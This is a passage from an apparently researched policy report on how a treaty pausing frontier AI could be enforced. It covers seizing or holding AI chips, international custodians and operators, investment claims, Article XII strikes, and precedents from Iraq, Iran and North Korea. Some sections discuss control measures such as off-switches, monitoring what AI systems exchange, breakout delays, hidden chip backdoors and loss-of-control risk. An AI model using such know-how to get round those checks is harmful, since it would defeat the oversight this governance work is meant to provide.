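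Britain has the most drastic emergency law of the four. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. They must show that an emergency threatens serious damage and that existing law may not be enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. Ministers did not use the Act even during the Covid pandemic.

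A company's chips might meet the test if someone was about to train a dangerous system on them, but probably would not during a pause with no immediate threat. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, includes a power to direct data centre operators on national security grounds. It concerns threats to computer systems, so lawyers would dispute whether it covered a threat from an AI model.

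In 2022, British ministers used a narrower law, the National Security and Investment Act, to make Nexperia sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip plant in Wales. An American company bought the plant. The order did not close it, whereas a pause treaty would usually close a plant and leave its owner in place.

### When owner, operator and site are in different countries

In the Gulf, control of a data centre can be split between two governments. The Emirati company G42, which has state investors, is building a large data centre campus with Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle. The government of the United Arab Emirates can send in the police or cut the power. The US government needs Emirati consent to send officials into the site, but it can order OpenAI and Oracle to stop using it, refuse licences for more chips and punish breaches of the licences it has granted.

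Under international law, a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, a rule the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case in 1927. A state may often regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, but enforcement there is up to the host state. Article V of the MIRI draft likewise makes each state responsible for the chips on its territory.

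A draft Saudi law of April 2025 would make an exception by letting foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under their own national law, somewhat like an embassy. If such a law applied to a site with AI chips, inspectors might need consent from two governments, so a treaty should state that the country where the site is remains responsible for the hardware.

A government can try to control a foreign subsidiary through its parent company, but the host country's courts may block it. In 1965 the US Treasury wanted an American company's French subsidiary to cancel an order of lorry trailers bound for China. A French court put an administrator in charge for three months, and he completed the order. In 1982 a Dutch court told another American subsidiary to deliver equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline despite an American embargo. Likewise, Nexperia's managers in Dongguan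 have resisted its head office in Nijmegen under the protection of Chinese authorities.

Such conflicts would be rare if both governments had joined the treaty, since they would give the company the same instructions. If only the home state had joined, it could still order its engineers to leave and its companies to stop sending software updates, but the chips would remain with the host. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states both security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work. The Gulf states have spent heavily to become hosts, so access might interest them more than most other states.

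### When a foreign owner could claim compensation

A foreign owner may have a remedy that a domestic one lacks. More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force, and many let a company take the host government to international arbitration. These treaties generally allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, by a proper procedure and with compensation. Expropriation can be indirect, meaning the owner keeps title but loses nearly all the value or control of the property.

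Wingtech is using this route against the Netherlands. In October 2025 it gave formal notice under the treaty between China and the Netherlands, which started a six-month period for reaching a settlement. It later said it would begin arbitration and claim more than $8 billion, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover*. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reported that legal experts think full compensation is unlikely.

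The Dutch government can argue that Wingtech still owns its shares and that an independent court removed its control because of mismanagement. Wingtech can cite a 1984 ruling by the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which awarded compensation to an American engineering firm after Iran put a temporary manager in charge of its joint business. The firm had kept its title, but the tribunal saw no sign that it would regain control. Wingtech's situation will become more like that firm's the longer the Dutch measures last.

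Owners would be less likely to win a claim against a general ban on training. Tribunals often accept that a state need not compensate investors for fair regulation that protects the public. In 2010 a tribunal rejected a claim by Chemtura, an American pesticide maker, over Canada's decision to phase out lindane for health reasons. A government would have a weaker defence if it closed only Chinese-owned data centres, or if it had promised in writing to let an investor train models in the country.

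National security is only a partial defence against claims for compensation. India cancelled a company's lease of satellite capacity in 2011, partly because its armed forces needed the radio spectrum. A tribunal decided that security justified taking 60% of the spectrum and that India owed compensation for the rest. The main investors were American, but they had invested through Mauritius, whose treaty with India let them bring the claim.

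Cloud companies could also bring claims under investment treaties. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, so Microsoft could not claim directly over a site in China, nor could Alibaba over a site in Virginia, but either might be able to claim through a subsidiary in a third country. The parties to a pause treaty could prevent many of these claims by agreeing that measures the treaty requires are not expropriation. That clause would not bind states outside the treaty, so their investors could still claim.

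## Could an international body own or run the hardware itself?

An international body could own AI chips or run data centres if governments created it by treaty and gave it the hardware. Governments have let such bodies inspect dangerous industries and store small amounts of dangerous material. No great power has let one run a major industry on its territory, although the United States proposed this for nuclear energy in 1946. Under a pause treaty, an international body could probably store surplus chips and run a small data centre for checking other sites. It probably couldn't run most of the world's AI hardware, at least while the United States and China both want to be able to resume development.

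### What each role requires

An inspector checks hardware that someone else holds, as the OPCW does in chemical plants. A custodian holds the hardware and controls access to it, and an operator decides what the chips compute. Ownership is separate from these roles, so an international body could own chips that a company runs.

| Role of the body | What it needs besides a founding treaty |
|---|---|
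| Inspector | A right of entry in national law; visas and immunity for its staff |
| Custodian | Legal personality; an agreement with the host state; protection of its property from seizure; guards or help from the host's police |
| Owner | Legal personality; money to buy chips, or governments that transfer them; national laws that recognise its title |
| Operator | Everything a custodian needs; engineers; contracts for power and spare parts; rules on who may use the computing power |

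To own hardware, an international body would need legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, sign contracts and bring claims in its own name. The International Court of Justice found in 1949 that the United Nations had international legal personality, although the UN Charter did not expressly say so. Negotiators who wanted a body to hold billions of dollars' worth of chips would do better to write legal personality into the treaty. Article III of the MIRI draft does not mention it, probably because the Coalition Technical Body would only coordinate the parties' work.

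Immunity stops the host's courts, police and tax officials from seizing the body's property, but in the United States it has gaps. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a 1945 statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have. People can sue foreign governments over commercial activities, so a body that rented computing power to American customers could face lawsuits unless the treaty or Congress protected it further.

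The body could hire guards to keep out thieves, but no international organisation has troops that could hold a site against the host's army. It would also need money to buy chips from companies, and a million H100s at the 2025 price would cost more than 60 times the IAEA's regular annual budget of roughly €400 million.

### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international consortium that alone could train models above a set size. It suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in the MIRI draft's ban. The consortium would work at a single secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Researchers would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private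 lives and face prison if they leaked secrets.

The consortium would need only a small share of the world's chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in existence, can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days using 8-bit numbers. The other owners would keep their hardware, and each member state would order cloud companies on its territory to block large runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think governments would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use. However, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so no outside cloud company would have a record of those runs.

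Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave out political feasibility and the legislation a ban would require. They expect the United States and a few other countries to stop large training runs first and agree on a treaty later.

This plan may not belong in a pause treaty, because the consortium would be exempt from the pause. Some supporters of a strict limit object that a dangerous system is dangerous whoever builds it. If runs above the limit are safe, other governments will want to carry them out too, and if nobody can tell whether they are safe, the consortium should not carry them out either.

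Hausenloy and colleagues would have the consortium start with models about as capable as existing ones, and stop if it could not show that they were safe. But this requires a reliable test of safety, and the lack of one is a main reason for a pause. Scher and colleagues also mention a globally monitored development project, but as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Pausing first makes more sense, since researchers would have had time to develop the test.

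### An organisation that controls most computing power

A more ambitious plan from 2026, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would put most advanced computing power under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would start with the largest existing data centres and gradually merge them into a few sites far from cities. It would control the chips used to run models as well as to train them, and monitor everything the AI systems exchanged with the outside world. Governments would get computing time under quotas that took account of population and need.

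Like the consortium, this organisation would develop new AI, but a large enough minority of member states could vote to make it pause, even if its leaders objected. The plan is attractive to countries with few chips because it offers them a share of computing power they could not afford to buy. The United States would lose the most, since it has the largest share today.

### Inspection backed by control of supply

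The proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would leave the hardware with its owners. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, inspect data centres and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards.

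Belfield argues that this threat would work because chips go out of date too quickly for countries to stockpile them. The chip supply chain is also easier to control than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

The threat would be weaker under a pause. If nobody may train larger models, a country has less need for the newest chips, and it could still exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with its old ones. The United States and China, which matter most, also make or design their own chips. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin among American allies, without China, and wants it to make frontier training safer rather than stop it. A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs. That partnership would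 also be an international operator, but Beijing would see it as belonging to the other side.

### Hardware in third countries

One of the optional measures in the MIRI draft would move important AI hardware to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's government left the treaty. Distance would not be a serious obstacle to running existing models. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.14 seconds to travel from California to Singapore and back, a delay few chatbot users would notice.

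Electricity would be a bigger obstacle to hosting the chips in small neutral states. At 700 watts each, 20.2 million chips would draw about 14 gigawatts before cooling, roughly twice Singapore's average electricity consumption, so these states could take only a fraction of the world's chips. Armed forces would also object to running their AI on machines that a foreign government could confiscate.

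The host would have to be willing to act against a great power. If the United States withdrew and demanded its chips back, Singapore would have to choose between breaking the treaty and defying an important security partner. An international custodian on the site might make refusal slightly easier, because the host could say the chips were not its to return, but it would not protect the host from sanctions.

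A smaller shared facility could help with verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a data centre that rival states would trust, possibly in a neutral country, where inspectors could repeat samples of operators' declared work. To repeat 0.1% of the work done on 20.2 million chips, inspectors would need about 20,000 chips. If those were H100s, the facility could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours, so other inspectors would have to watch it as well.

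Each side would suspect the chips themselves, because a state's intelligence service might have persuaded a supplier such as Nvidia, TSMC or Micron to build in a hidden way of reading or altering results. Open-source processors are easier to check but much slower. Establishing enough trust might take years of joint engineering, though several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with suspect chips. Running the facility would still be a modest first task for an international operator, because the facility would serve inspectors without replacing anyone's business.

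### Why international ownership failed in 1946

The idea that an international body should run a dangerous technology goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior US State Department official, led the committee that commissioned it. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, David Lilienthal and three other advisers did most of the drafting. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that made material for bombs. National governments and companies could carry out less dangerous work under licence.

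The advisers thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could lawfully run a plant for peaceful purposes and secretly divert its output. If only the Authority could run such plants, any other plant would break the rules whatever its purpose, and inspectors would not have to guess what anyone intended.

This reasoning applies well to AI because inspectors find it hard to tell forbidden training from permitted work. If only an international body could run large clusters, any other large cluster would be a violation. But the nuclear power industry did not yet exist in 1946, so the Authority would have displaced few private businesses. A similar rule for AI would take working data centres away from Amazon, Alibaba and their competitors.

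Bernard Baruch presented an American plan based on the report to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. It also insisted on keeping its veto and rejected foreign ownership of its mines and plants. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council never put it into effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

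The dispute over timing would probably return. In 1946 the Soviet government, which was already building its own bomb, would have had to open its territory while the United States still had a monopoly. China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons then, which should make a bargain easier. But if American companies didn't have to hand over their chips until the last stage, China would have the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had.

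### What Europe pooled

An international body owns nuclear material in Europe, but this changes little in practice. Under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil plants. Article 87 gives the lawful holders an unlimited right to use and consume the material, so a French power company buys and burns its fuel much as if it owned it. Material for French nuclear weapons is outside the system.

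Euratom's real influence comes from its inspectors, its role in supply contracts and its power to punish. For serious breaches, the European Commission can withdraw nuclear material or place a company under outside administrators for up to four months. In 1990 it placed a fuel plant in Lingen, Germany, under administrators after uranium had left for the United States without proper records. Formal ownership did not help Euratom keep material when Britain left. Title to the material in British plants passed mostly to the companies and public bodies that already held it.

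A treaty could make an international body the owner of all large AI clusters and let companies keep using them. Courts might then be more willing to approve removing chips from a violator. But companies could demand compensation for losing ownership, and the host government would still control physical access to the clusters.

The European Coal and Steel Community is a different model, in which a supranational body had strong powers over an industry it did not own. Its High Authority began work in 1952, 27 months after the French government proposed it, and was independent of the six member governments. It could fine companies and tax their output. In a severe crisis it could also limit production, with the governments' consent. Article 83 of the Community's treaty left the ownership of mines and steelworks unchanged.

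In 1959 the governments refused the High Authority's request to limit coal production, but from 1980 to 1988 its successor, the European Commission, set compulsory production quotas for steelmakers. Those quotas are a useful precedent for a cap on AI chip production, since an international body set the limits and the companies kept their plants.

The Multi-Sovereign strategy models its organisation's fast decision-making on the High Authority, but the High Authority never ran a mine or decided who could use the steel. It also covered only six West European countries, five of which were military allies. Its record is much stronger evidence that an international body can regulate an industry than that it can operate one.

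### What the IAEA may store

The IAEA's statute gives it wider powers than it has used. The Agency can require states under certain safeguards arrangements to deposit surplus plutonium with it, and must return the plutonium when they need it for permitted purposes. Governments discussed an international plutonium store between 1978 and 1982 but could not agree on one. The statute also requires the Agency to protect the material it holds against "forcible seizure" and to avoid storing large amounts in any one country or region.

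The Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. A Kazakh company runs the store, and Kazakhstan provides security. Countries can buy from the reserve if they lose their normal supply of reactor fuel and meet the conditions. The Agency needed an agreement with Kazakhstan, and separate ones with Russia and China to move fuel through their territory.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million for a uranium reserve in 2006. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019. The reserve holds 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years, while the world has more than 400 reactors. An international body can therefore own dangerous material on foreign soil, but this reserve is small, and stored uranium needs no engineers to operate it.

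An AI treaty could use a similar store for chips that inspectors cannot monitor or that a state has to surrender. The MIRI draft does not specify who would hold surrendered hardware. A site with 100,000 H100s would have about 12,500 standard servers, which would weigh some 1,600 tonnes in total and fit in a large warehouse. The chips would lose most of their value within a few years, so owners would resist storing them for long.

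### Would states trust a neutral holder?

A neutral holder would be most useful when neither of two rivals will let the other keep something. Washington would never send surplus chips to a Chinese warehouse, but it might agree to send them to an IAEA-style depot in a third country. Companies might also prefer to show their records to international staff who had to keep them confidential.

Great powers, however, have usually wanted to verify compliance themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. An international body can also lose its neutrality, as UNSCOM did when American intelligence used its access in Iraq to gather information for Washington. Under the MIRI draft, only members of the Executive Council would pay for the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would fund all of it. Other countries might not regard such a body as neutral.

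Having an international body run the hardware would make breakout somewhat harder. If foreign staff held the passwords and the keys to the chips, a host government that seized the site by force would need time to regain control, while a government that runs its own site can start training within hours of expelling the inspectors. The seizure would also be obvious. But the host would have the machines, the power supply and probably many of the engineers, so the extra delay might be only days or weeks.

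The greatest weakness of any international site is that the host country physically controls it. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mainly French and British, and Egyptian officials took over its offices the same night. The shareholders eventually received compensation, but Egypt kept the canal. An international owner of chips might win a legal case and still never get the hardware back.

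The Acheson–Lilienthal report suggested spreading nuclear plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. If AI sites were spread the same way and China seized those on its territory, the United States could seize those on its own. That would preserve the balance between them but restart the race that a pause treaty should prevent. Sites in countries with little AI expertise would be safer, although a stronger neighbour might threaten them.

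### Concentrated power and the proposed checks

The more computing power an international body runs, the more harm its leaders could do if they misused it or came under one government's control. *Taking control* (2023) claims that the multinational consortium would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. It is hard to see how voters could oversee a closed site where even the researchers know only their own part of the work.

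Scher and colleagues concede that centralised chips and monitoring could help an authoritarian government. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They would also keep the authorities' powers narrow, require transparency and give several states a share of control. The comparison with an unrestricted race is fair, but governments could also choose a treaty that leaves the chips with their owners, which carries less risk of concentrated power than an international operator.

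The Multi-Sovereign strategy has more specific safeguards. The organisation could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences against its misuse, and member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms. Members would also hold off-switches for the data centres, which would work if enough members, perhaps 30% or more, used them together. As a last resort, a state could attack a site without asking anyone, which is one reason to build the sites far from cities.

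If 100 states joined with one vote each, 30 could shut a site down. A government that was misusing a site could not easily protect its project, because 70 other states would have to decline to vote for a shutdown. But 30 states could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute, and the European Union's 27 members would need only three more votes. A higher threshold would reduce that risk but make it easier to shield a violator.

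The switches would also have to work against whoever physically held the chips, and Ansari notes that such controls are not ready yet. Until they are, the final check on the organisation would be military force, which only a few members could use. The protection from concentrated power that the strategy promises small states would therefore be weakest in the years when they first handed over their chips.

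These concerns apply much less to a custodian. A depot for switched-off chips gives its director no advanced AI to misuse, and members can check the seals. If the depot's power connection is too small to run the chips, an outsider can confirm from the electricity supply alone that nobody is training a model there.

### Slow decisions and leaks

An international body that ran a data centre could stop a suspicious training run there within minutes, without asking the owner or waiting for a vote. But creating the body would take longer than the 120 days the MIRI draft gives states to gather their chips. Even the Coal and Steel Community, which governments set up unusually quickly, took more than two years to start work. An international body could at best take over some sites later, after national authorities had secured them.

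Leaks are a particular danger for a body that develops new AI. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that secrets can be kept. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other Soviet agents inside the project passed bomb designs to Moscow.

A multinational staff makes vetting harder. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked as an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and they helped it build nuclear weapons. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between open membership and security. They would let all countries join the treaty but admit only carefully selected researchers to the most sensitive work. Countries excluded from that work would have to trust what the others told them. A depot for switched-off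 chips has no new models or training methods to steal, so it could recruit from every member state.

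## Who would act against a state that refuses?

Under the MIRI draft, individual states would act. Article XII lets any party sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in another country to prevent a superintelligence, and the treaty's own staff have no forces. Such an attack would usually break the UN Charter unless the Security Council had authorised it. Attacking the United States or China would also risk nuclear war, so each could do little to punish the other except cut trade or resume its own AI development.

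### What Article XII allows

Article XII of the MIRI draft calls these measures Protective Actions. A party may take one if it has "credible evidence" that a state or another actor, such as a company, is working on a superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The work must aim at superintelligence, so a firm that hid 40 chips to forecast the weather would break Article V but would not be subject to Protective Actions. A foreign government would have to infer that aim from the size of a training run, the secrecy around it and reports from its spies.

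Except in emergencies, the state taking action must try milder measures first. The draft lists trade restrictions and sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, the state may use cyber operations, intercept or seize chip clusters, destroy hardware by military means, or disable facilities that directly support the forbidden work. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not be used to take territory, change a government or extract resources.

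The state taking Protective Action must publish a statement when the action starts, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, and promise to stop once specified conditions are met. The other parties agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If the action was unnecessary, excessive or badly aimed, the Council can respond with the measures in Article XI, such as a call for sanctions.

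| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the evidence is credible | The acting state |
| Whether milder measures have failed, or time is too short for them | The acting state |
| What to attack, and how | The acting state |
| When to stop | The acting state, unless the coalition first certifies that the work has ended or someone verifies that the chips are surrendered or destroyed |
| Whether the action was justified | The Executive Council, afterwards and by consensus |

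Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. They prefer to write the threat down because they expect a clear one to deter better and a written clause can set limits. But every party would hold this right, including those with motives other than enforcing the treaty. Pakistan, for example, could cite Article XII to justify a strike on an Indian data centre. Most of the evidence would come from the acting state's own intelligence services, which can be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that did not exist. If the acting state sat on the Council, it could also block any finding against itself.

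### Seizing chips in another country

A state would practically have to invade to seize a large cluster on foreign soil. The servers at a site with 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes, and soldiers would have to hold the building while others removed the hardware. Destroying the transformers or cooling equipment would be far easier.

Chips in transit are easier to seize, although a warship on the high seas generally needs permission from a ship's flag state to take its cargo. In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded a freighter from North Korea and found Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship continue to Yemen because it had no legal ground to take the missiles. Less than a year later, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was easier to stop because its German owner agreed to divert it to Italy.

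A pause treaty could give the parties advance permission to search each other's ships for AI chips. This would not stop smuggling by air. A thousand H100s in standard servers weigh about 16 tonnes, well within the capacity of one cargo plane.

### What the UN Charter permits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence. *Internet Attacks*, an early paper on conflict over computer networks, explains that a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation under Chapter VII. A state may also let foreign forces operate on its territory.

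#### Authorisation by the Security Council

The Security Council offers the safest legal route. It can order sanctions or authorise force against a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If a smaller country were building a superintelligence, the United States and China would probably vote together because they had already agreed on the treaty, but Russia, Britain or France could still veto the resolution.

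#### Is a data centre an armed attack?

The MIRI draft relies instead on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and held that even supplying weapons to rebels did not qualify. People who train a model in a data centre are not attacking anyone and may intend no harm. MIRI worries that they would lose control of the model.

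Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the need for self-defence must leave "no moment for deliberation". A four-month training run leaves plenty of time to deliberate. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, accepts force against an attack already set in motion, but not against a threat that might develop later. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq.

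Supporters of Article XII could reply that the last chance to prevent a disaster comes long before the disaster. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states should judge imminence partly by the scale of the likely harm and by whether they would get another opportunity to prevent it. On that view, the last chance to stop a superintelligence might be the day before training finishes. But Bethlehem was writing about armed groups that intend to attack. To use his argument here, a government would have to show that a particular training run would probably produce an uncontrollable system, and nobody knows how much computation that takes. A UN panel took a more cautious position in 2004, saying that a state that fears a serious but distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

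According to *Cyber Warfare* (2019), some legal experts judge a cyberattack by its results, so one that causes violent damage can count as an armed attack. *Internet Attacks* concludes that the United States could respond with military force if a foreign state destroyed or seriously damaged the New York Stock Exchange with a computer virus. By the same reasoning, a cyberattack that wrecked a data centre could give the host country a right to fight back.

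Bombing a data centre would raise further legal questions, because the people who work there are civilians. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that human rights law typically allows lethal force to prevent an imminent threat to life, or during armed conflict within the rules of war. Those rules permit attacks only on targets that contribute effectively to military action, and a commercial data centre may not. They also forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, so an attack on a data centre that also served hospitals would be especially hard to justify.

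#### Can a state consent in advance?

A party to the treaty might have consented to action against it by signing. The precedents are not encouraging. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey signed a treaty with Cyprus that reserved their right to take action if someone overturned the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force. The African Union's founding act of 2000 lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The members have to decide this together, and they have never carried out such an intervention.

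The government under attack would also say that it no longer consented. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops without any formality. Defenders of Article XII could answer that a treaty right is harder to revoke than an informal invitation, and that parties must give 12 months' notice before leaving the treaty. That argument is reasonable but untested for a clause this broad. Even if courts accepted it, the consent would cover only what Article XII permits, and no treaty can legalise aggression.

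#### States that never signed

Under the general law of treaties, an agreement creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. Article XII still applies to non-parties and describes their AI work as a violation of articles they never agreed to. The parties' promise not to retaliate does not bind non-parties either, so a non-party could lawfully defend itself against a Protective Action that had no other legal basis.

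The Security Council could close much of this gap. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every country, including those outside the relevant treaties, to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups. The United States and China could propose a similar resolution on AI training when the pause treaty took effect. They would have a better chance of getting it adopted then than during a crisis, when a particular government would be asking Russia to protect it.

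*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* suggests another answer, based on the right to life, which states already have duties to protect. It argues that no legitimate goal, including medical research and national defence, could justify AI development that ended in human extinction. If a court agreed, a state that had not joined the treaty might still be breaking the law. Other states could then respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make a wrongdoer comply. Countermeasures may not include force, so the argument supports trade restrictions much better than air strikes.

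Scher and colleagues write more bluntly that no agreement can prevent a state from taking whatever action it considers necessary for its own security. This is probably right as a prediction, but the law would still affect whether the action succeeded. A government that attacks without a clear legal basis will find it harder to borrow air bases, get overflight rights and persuade others to join its sanctions.

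### How enforcement went in earlier cases

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, Iraq and Iran as precedents. Other governments acted against all three, but mostly without resolving the problem that had led them to act.

#### North Korea

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Five days after the test, the Security Council imposed sanctions. The Council never authorised force, but it kept tightening the sanctions until 2017, by which time North Korea had carried out six tests. The United States had considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but feared that North Korea would respond by shelling Seoul. Reuters reported in 2015 that an American attempt at cyber sabotage had failed because the attackers could not reach the isolated computers that ran the weapons programme.

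Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, takes a more favourable view of the sanctions. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he points out that many countries comply at least by not helping to fund North Korea's nuclear programme. He also shows a map of countries that had violated the sanctions. The restrictions probably made the weapons slower and more expensive to build, but North Korea now has several dozen warheads. Monitoring has also weakened. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who tracked violations, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

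Other governments did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon, though they had almost four years between its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first test. A country that already had 100,000 AI chips might need only a few months to complete a very large training run.

#### Iraq in 1998

In December 1998 UNSCOM, the commission that had been dismantling Iraq's weapons, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The United States and Britain then bombed about a hundred targets over four days in Operation Desert Fox. They had no new authorisation from the Security Council, but argued that resolutions from the Gulf War already permitted the strikes. Russia and China rejected that interpretation.

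American officials estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile programme by at least a year. However, the inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out until November 2002. During those years foreign governments knew less about Iraq's weapons than they had before the strikes, and their uncertainty helped make the case for the 2003 invasion.

#### Iran

Governments have tried nearly every measure in Article XII against Iran. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, malicious software, to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Iran replaced them and had about 19,000 by 2015. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

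The Security Council had authorised neither attack. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, argued that Israel had acted unlawfully because there was no good public evidence that Iran was about to attack it. His reasoning would apply more strongly to an attack on a data centre, which is not a weapons plant.

The strikes also left a large stock of uranium unaccounted for. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors had recorded 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran has since barred inspectors from the bombed sites. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November 2026 that they could not return until the war was over, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suspected that the request for access was meant to find out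 how well American weapons had worked. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

However, the attacks seem to have kept known enrichment plants out of use for more than a year. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged plants since June 2025, La Nouvelle Tribune reported.

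A strike on an AI project could produce the same mixed result. The chips, like the centrifuges, fill large buildings that a missile can hit. But the owner can move a finished model beforehand, as with the uranium. Moving a model is even easier, because anyone with access can copy the file. The attacker would have to bomb the data centre before training ended, and would need to know when that was.

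#### The return of UN sanctions

Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran on 27 September 2025. They used a procedure called snapback, which the Security Council had approved with the 2015 nuclear deal. If a participant in the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

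Russia and China have obstructed the sanctions since then. The Council never approved the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, as AP reported. Russia calls the snapback illegal. Iran's government claims that the underlying resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that nothing remains to enforce, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

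The conflict has since spread far beyond nuclear plants. American and Israeli strikes began a new war on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, which soon broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The strait used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. In early December Iran was refusing to reopen it, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and President Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

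Article XII forbids regime change and requires a state to stop its action once the threat has gone. Iran's case shows that such limits may matter little after the first attack, because the country under attack also decides how long the fighting lasts and what it is about.

### Denying chips to outsiders

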